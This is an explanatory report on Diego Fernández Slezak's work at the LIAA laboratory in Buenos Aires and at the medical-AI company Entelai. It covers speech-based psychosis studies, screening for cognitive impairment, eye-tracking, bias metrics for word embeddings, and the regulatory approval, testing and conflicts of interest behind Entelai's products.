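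Researchers have also questioned whether similarity between vectors is a good measure of coherence. *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts*, published in February 2026, tested the average similarity of consecutive words in three languages. With vectors from a modern language model, the correlation was positive in English, negative in Chinese and insignificant in Danish. The researchers concluded that their results did not support using this average as a sign of coherence. The New York study compared whole phrases and used the minimum similarity, so the criticism does not apply to it directly. There is reason to expect a similar problem, though, because someone who keeps repeating the same phrase would get a perfect score of 1.

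Large language models have since made it possible to rate the symptoms people describe, whereas the 2015 method measured how they spoke. Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, tested 11 models this way on partial transcripts of interviews with 373 people, most of them at high risk. The best model judged whether someone met the criteria for high risk with 80% accuracy, 93% sensitivity and 58% specificity. These rates imply that about 63% of the assessments were of people who met the criteria, so calling everyone high-risk would have been about 63% accurate.

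The model is therefore useful but raises many false alarms. Two experts examined the 15 ratings furthest from the researchers' own and found that in just over half, the model had treated ordinary experiences, such as mistrust after being badly treated, as symptoms. The study also differed from that of Bedi and colleagues, who predicted whether people would later develop psychosis. Here the model assessed whether a person is currently at risk, which a trained interviewer can already establish in up to two hours.

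The interviews came from the Accelerating Medicines Partnership Schizophrenia project, which follows high-risk people over time at many sites. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores* (2026) describes the project's large collection of interview transcripts and repeated clinical assessments. Researchers could use these to set a speech-based rule in advance and test it on people whose data were not used to design it, which neither the 2015 nor the 2018 study fully did.

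## The Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Entelai

The Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (LIAA, from its Spanish initials) belongs to both the Departamento de Computación and the ICC. Fleni's *Simposio IA 2025* (2025), the programme of the symposium he addressed that April, calls Fernández Slezak the laboratory's "creator and director". Tech Health Science's report of the event uses the same words and probably took them from the programme, so the two count as one source. El Cronista had already called him the laboratory's director in its profile after the Google award, but did not mention who founded it.

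That profile is also the earliest evidence of the laboratory, whose exact founding year is unknown. The latest dated evidence that he directed it is the April 2025 programme, and it is unconfirmed whether he still did in 2026.

### Research areas and senior researchers

The LIAA's home page describes six areas of research: the use of internet data to study human thought, spoken language, brain signals, the mathematics of randomness and logic, eye movements in everyday tasks, and the development of self-control in children from poor households. The page is probably old, since it lists a talking machine that people cannot tell from a human as an ultimate goal, and its section on brain signals starts with a technique that Fernández Slezak published on in 2012.

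LIAA's publication list, *Producción Académica*, is a better guide to the laboratory's current work. Of its twelve entries for 2026, at least seven are by Enzo Ferrante, three by Juan Kamienkowski and one by Fernández Slezak, written with Kamienkowski. Most of Ferrante's are about medical images, a subject missing from the home page. One is about estimating how far a doctor can trust a program's outline of the organs in a chest X-ray.

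Kamienkowski studies how people read and search a scene, often by recording eye movements and brain activity together. According to CONICET, Kamienkowski, Lara Gauder and Jazmín Vidal were on the ICC's board by March 2026, but Fernández Slezak was not. Gauder and Vidal work on speech at the laboratory. Luciana Ferrer, who has a doctorate from Stanford, leads much of the speech research and works on how to measure a classifier's performance. Ferrante, Ferrer and Fernández Slezak wrote *¿Aprendizaje automágico?* (2023), a book on machine learning, with three other researchers. The Departamento de Computación, UBA, includes it among its publications.

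### Students

Facundo Carrillo, who worked on the psychosis studies, was a doctoral student at the laboratory when Facebook gave him a fellowship in 2018. He and another LIAA student, Sergio Romano, took two of the six places for "emerging scholars", according to the bulletin of the Departamento de Computación, UBA. More than 800 people from around the world had applied.

Fernández Slezak supervises researchers who work on varied subjects far from psychiatry. CONICET's *Fernandez Slezak, Diego* lists Fermín Travi among the scholars he directs. Travi works mainly on reading and eye movements, and was also first author of a 2024 paper on how long COVID affects the brain's networks. Francisco Cossavella, a cognitive psychologist whom Fernández Slezak supervises with Kamienkowski, models how people move to a musical beat, according to the LIAA.

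### Screening for cognitive impairment

In the project closest to his earlier work on speech, Fernández Slezak and Lucía Crivelli of Fleni want to detect mild cognitive impairment without a full cognitive assessment. Mild cognitive impairment is a loss of memory or thinking ability that goes beyond normal ageing but still lets a person live independently. It often comes before dementia, though many people with it never develop dementia.

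Crivelli explained the method to Tech Health Science. Participants do several tasks while the team films and records them. One program analyses their language and another, Facemesh, tracks their facial movements. She hypothesises that people with early impairment move their eyes and faces differently when they try to remember something. She hopes to put the software on mobile phones, where it could identify people who need a proper examination.

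The team has presented two small studies of people recruited at Fleni. *Multi‐modal AI screening for MCI and Alzheimer's Disease* (Belloli, Keller and colleagues, 2025) covered 42 people aged 60 to 89, of whom 12 had mild cognitive impairment. *Multimodal AI Markers for aMCI Detection* (Keller, Belloli and colleagues, 2025) covered 59 people, of whom 29 had the amnestic form, which mainly affects memory. Each study included 30 healthy participants, some of whom may have taken part in both.

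The second sample allows a fairer test because calling everyone healthy would be right only 51% of the time, compared with 71% in the first. But it is still so small that if a program found 24 of the 29 patients, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 64% to 94%. That precision is enough to judge whether the idea deserves a larger study, but not to set up a screening service.

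Sound quality is another worry. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets with Heterogeneous Recording Conditions* (2024), by Gauder, Ferrer and others, deals with speech recorded in different conditions. If a clinic records its patients in one room and its healthy volunteers in another, a program can tell them apart by the echo. Recording on mobile phones would add many more rooms and microphones. Gauder and Ferrer also co-wrote the 59-person study, so the team knows about the problem.

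A screening program would also face a population in which most people are healthy, unlike the 59 participants. Ferrer's *No Need for Ad-hoc Substitutes* (2025) argues for judging classifiers by their expected cost, which takes this into account. For a test with two outcomes, and no cost for correct answers, it is

expected cost = (share of people who are ill × share of them missed × cost of a miss) + (share who are healthy × share of them flagged × cost of a false alarm)

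Suppose that 10% of the people screened have the condition, and that a test detects it in 80% of those who have it and correctly clears 80% of those who don't. In the table, the cost of a false alarm is 1.

| Policy | Expected cost if a miss costs 1 | Expected cost if a miss costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Use the test | 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20 | 0.10 + 0.18 = 0.28 |
| Call everyone healthy | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Call everyone impaired | 0.90 | 0.90 |

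The test does more harm than good if the two mistakes are equally bad, but it is well worth having if a miss is five times as bad as the other mistake. No accuracy figure can settle whether to use it, because someone has to decide how much harm each mistake does.

### Eye movements in reading

*Cuentos* (2026), by Travi, Bianchi, Fernández Slezak and Kamienkowski, is a large collection of eye-movement recordings from people reading stories in Spanish. A reader's eyes jump from one point to another, pausing for about a quarter of a second each time. They tend to skip words that are short or easy to guess and to stay longer on unexpected ones, so an eye tracker can continuously record where a text was difficult without interrupting the reader with questions.

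One use for such data is to test whether language models find the same words difficult as people do. Researchers usually measure this by surprisal:

surprisal of a word = −log₂(probability of the word, given the words before it)

A word that the model gives a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. If the model's predictions resemble a human reader's, people should spend longer on the second word. Bianchi, Travi and Kamienkowski had already modelled reading with language models in 2025. *Cuentos* is valuable mainly because other researchers can use the recordings to test their own models in Spanish, since much of the existing data is in English.

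### Interactions among many variables

THOI (2025) is a software library that Fernández Slezak wrote with four other researchers, including Laouen Belloli, first author of the 42-person study. It measures higher-order interactions, which are relationships among three or more variables that pairwise comparisons can miss.

If you toss two coins and record whether they match, knowing how one coin landed doesn't help you predict the other coin or whether they match. But any two of these three facts determine the third. A researcher who looked only at pairs would conclude that the three were unrelated.

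A common measure of such relationships is the O-information:

Ω = (*n* − 2)*H*(all) + Σ<sub>i</sub> [*H*(*X*<sub>i</sub>) − *H*(all except *X*<sub>i</sub>)]

Here *n* is the number of variables and *H* is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. A positive value means the variables mostly repeat the same information, while a negative value means much of the information appears only when they are taken together.

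| | Three copies of one coin toss | Two coins and whether they match |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each variable | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy of any two | 1 | 2 |
| Entropy of all three | 1 | 2 |
| Ω | 1 + 3(1 − 1) = 1 | 2 + 3(1 − 2) = −1 |

The difficulty is the number of groups to check. Twenty brain regions form 1,048,365 groups of three or more, and thirty form over a billion. THOI uses batch processing to calculate many groups at once. This makes larger studies practical, but each extra region still roughly doubles the work. A search through a million groups will also turn up some striking ones by chance.

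### Word frequency and measures of bias

In 2022 and 2023 Fernández Slezak co-wrote several papers on flaws in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. They include *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings* (2022) and a follow-up, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics* (2023). At the time, researchers often used embeddings to look for stereotypes in large collections of text. Attention has since moved to chatbots' answers.

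The usual method compared a word's vector with those of female words such as "she" and male words such as "he". If "nurse" lay closer to the female words, the researchers counted this as a female bias in the texts. But a word's vector also depends on how common the word is, so two words could get different bias scores only because one was rarer.

Another of the 2023 papers proposed a measure based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. The algebra shows the attraction. For a word *w*, female words *F* and male words *M*,

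PMI(*w*, *F*) − PMI(*w*, *M*) = log [*p*(*w*, *F*) / *p*(*w*)*p*(*F*)] − log [*p*(*w*, *M*) / *p*(*w*)*p*(*M*)] = log [*p*(*w* | *F*) / *p*(*w* | *M*)]

The word's own frequency, *p*(*w*), cancels out. If "nurse" makes up 30 of every 10,000 words near female words and 10 of every 10,000 near male ones, the ratio is 3. A word ten times rarer, with counts of 3 and 1, would have the same ratio but much weaker evidence for it, which a significance test can take into account.

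This research also bears on the psychosis studies, whose coherence score was an average of similarities between vectors. *The Dependence on Frequency of Word Embedding Similarity Measures* (2022) extends the criticism from bias scores to similarity itself. If the older vectors used in the psychosis studies have the same flaw, a patient's coherence score could rise or fall with the choice of common or rare words, even if the train of thought stayed the same.

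### How Entelai began

Mauricio Farez, who founded Entelai with Fernández Slezak, is a neurologist at Fleni and a CONICET researcher who specialises in multiple sclerosis. In this disease the immune system attacks the insulation around nerve fibres and leaves damaged patches, or lesions, in the brain and spinal cord. Farez's *Mi viaje de la academia a la implementación* tells the company's story as a voyage home like Odysseus's, with an island for each obstacle.

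He writes that both men had fairly successful academic careers but felt empty after each publication because their work had no effect on anyone's life. In 2015 he spent a month in the United States, sleeping in a laboratory, to finish a study that led to a good paper and the same empty feeling. He and Fernández Slezak met at events, found that they shared this frustration, and founded the company in 2017.

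They began with brain scans. Farez writes that the software quantifies "brain activity" and lesions, though "brain activity" is probably a loose term for brain volume, the subject of the company's published work. A scan is made up of small cubes, and the program marks those that belong to a lesion and adds up their volume. If each cube measures one cubic millimetre, 8,000 marked cubes mean 8 millilitres of damaged tissue. The program can measure parts of the brain in the same way. A doctor can then compare this year's figure with last year's instead of judging by eye.

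### Approval, doctors and payment

In 2018 the founders took the software to ANMAT, Argentina's regulator of medicines and medical devices. Officials asked whether it was a drug or a machine, and whether the company's office had a storeroom for drugs. It didn't, so the company had to add one. Approval took more than a year. Farez says Entelai was the first company to get it in Argentina, and that approval from ANVISA, the Brazilian regulator, followed. He found the process painful but thinks outside audits and quality standards improved the product.

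Doctors were harder to convince. Farez calls his profession conservative and says the first reactions were very tough. The company therefore turned to hospitals in Brazil, its largest market, that already used a similar American system. It offered them local support and software trained on Latin American data, which Farez says was also more precise. The Albert Einstein hospital switched to the company's software. Farez gives part of the credit to asking doctors what they wanted the software for and fitting it to their habits.

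In an article written after the 2023 Konex awards, he claims that more than 60 large hospitals in Latin America use the system. This is the company's own figure, and he doesn't explain how it was counted or how often doctors in those hospitals open the results.

The next problem was getting hospitals to pay. Medical directors wanted the software, but their systems managers asked whether they could have it for free. Farez concludes that a hospital will not adopt even good AI without a business model behind it, particularly in a country where, he complains, a doctor's consultation fee doesn't cover a coffee. He says the company found a sustainable model with its clients but doesn't describe it.

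In 2019 Entelai began building virtual assistants that talk directly to patients, and lawyers for hospitals and private health insurers raised objections. Farez does not say which law, if any, was an obstacle. He came to regard the lawyers' work as necessary, and says it led to better ways of communicating with patients. Gustavo Sevlever, Fleni's research director, told Tech Health Science in 2025 that Fleni used an Entelai chatbot, still under development, to book appointments, take a short history and judge whether a patient should come to the emergency room.

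### Published tests of the software

Chaves, Serra and colleagues used real-world scans to test the robustness and generalisation of a network that marks multiple sclerosis lesions, in a study published in *European Radiology* in 2024. A robust program gives nearly the same answer when the same patient has a second scan, and one that generalises works on scans from machines it was not trained on. Fernández Slezak co-wrote a paper in 2020 on adapting lesion software to scans from different centres.

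Total volume is not enough to judge such a program. If an expert and the software each mark 10 millilitres but agree on only 7 of them, the totals match perfectly while nearly a third of the marked tissue is in the wrong place. Researchers therefore commonly use the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × volume marked by both / (volume marked by the expert + volume marked by the software)

This gives 0.7 in the example, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The same error lowers the score more for small lesions. If the software shifts a lesion three cubes wide by one cube, the score is 0.67, while the same shift on a lesion ten cubes wide gives 0.9. A fair test should therefore also report how well two experts agree on the same scans.

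A program can mark lesions correctly and still make no difference to patients. Farez says that the company was obsessed with whether its software made a difference, and that it ran a large study with multiple sclerosis experts from the Argentine Neurological Society. Doctors who saw the AI's measurements changed the medication and prognosis they gave for the same patient. He concludes that they were treating patients better, but this doesn't follow, because a wrong measurement can also change a prescription. To show a benefit, the company would need to compare relapses or disability between patients whose doctors had the software and similar patients whose doctors did not.

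The virtual assistants have also been tested in published studies. Lucas Alessandro was first author of two in 2025, one on emergency triage in neurology and the other on diagnosing chronic ataxias, which affect the coordination of movement. CONICET's *Desarrollan un asistente virtual de IA altamente preciso* presents the ataxia assistant as highly accurate, fast and easy to use.

Many of the people testing these products have ties to the company. According to Fleni, Alessandro is both a neurology coordinator there and product owner of Entelai Doc. Pilar Ananía, who co-wrote the *European Radiology* study, is product owner of Entelai Pic, the imaging software. She, Farez, Fernández Slezak and three others wrote a 2024 conference paper on using brain volume to distinguish multiple sclerosis from other diseases. Enzo Ferrante's profile on The Org, a website of company staff charts, lists him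 as an AI adviser to Entelai, though this is weaker evidence. Such ties are normal when a company tests its own product, and they do not make the results wrong. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the software would have good reason to want a test by people with no stake in it, and Fleni's doctors are not well placed to provide one.

Fernández Slezak's position at Entelai is less clear than his colleagues'. The 2025 programme lists Farez as chief executive and names the two product owners, but describes Fernández Slezak only as a co-founder, as does ASIPI's *Diego Fernández Slezak* in 2024. Any executive post or shareholding is unconfirmed. His academic work still overlaps with the company's business. CONICET's *Internal doctoral fellowship* describes a student of his at the ICC who finished a first degree in 2026 and is now working on AI agents that help neurologists diagnose patients.
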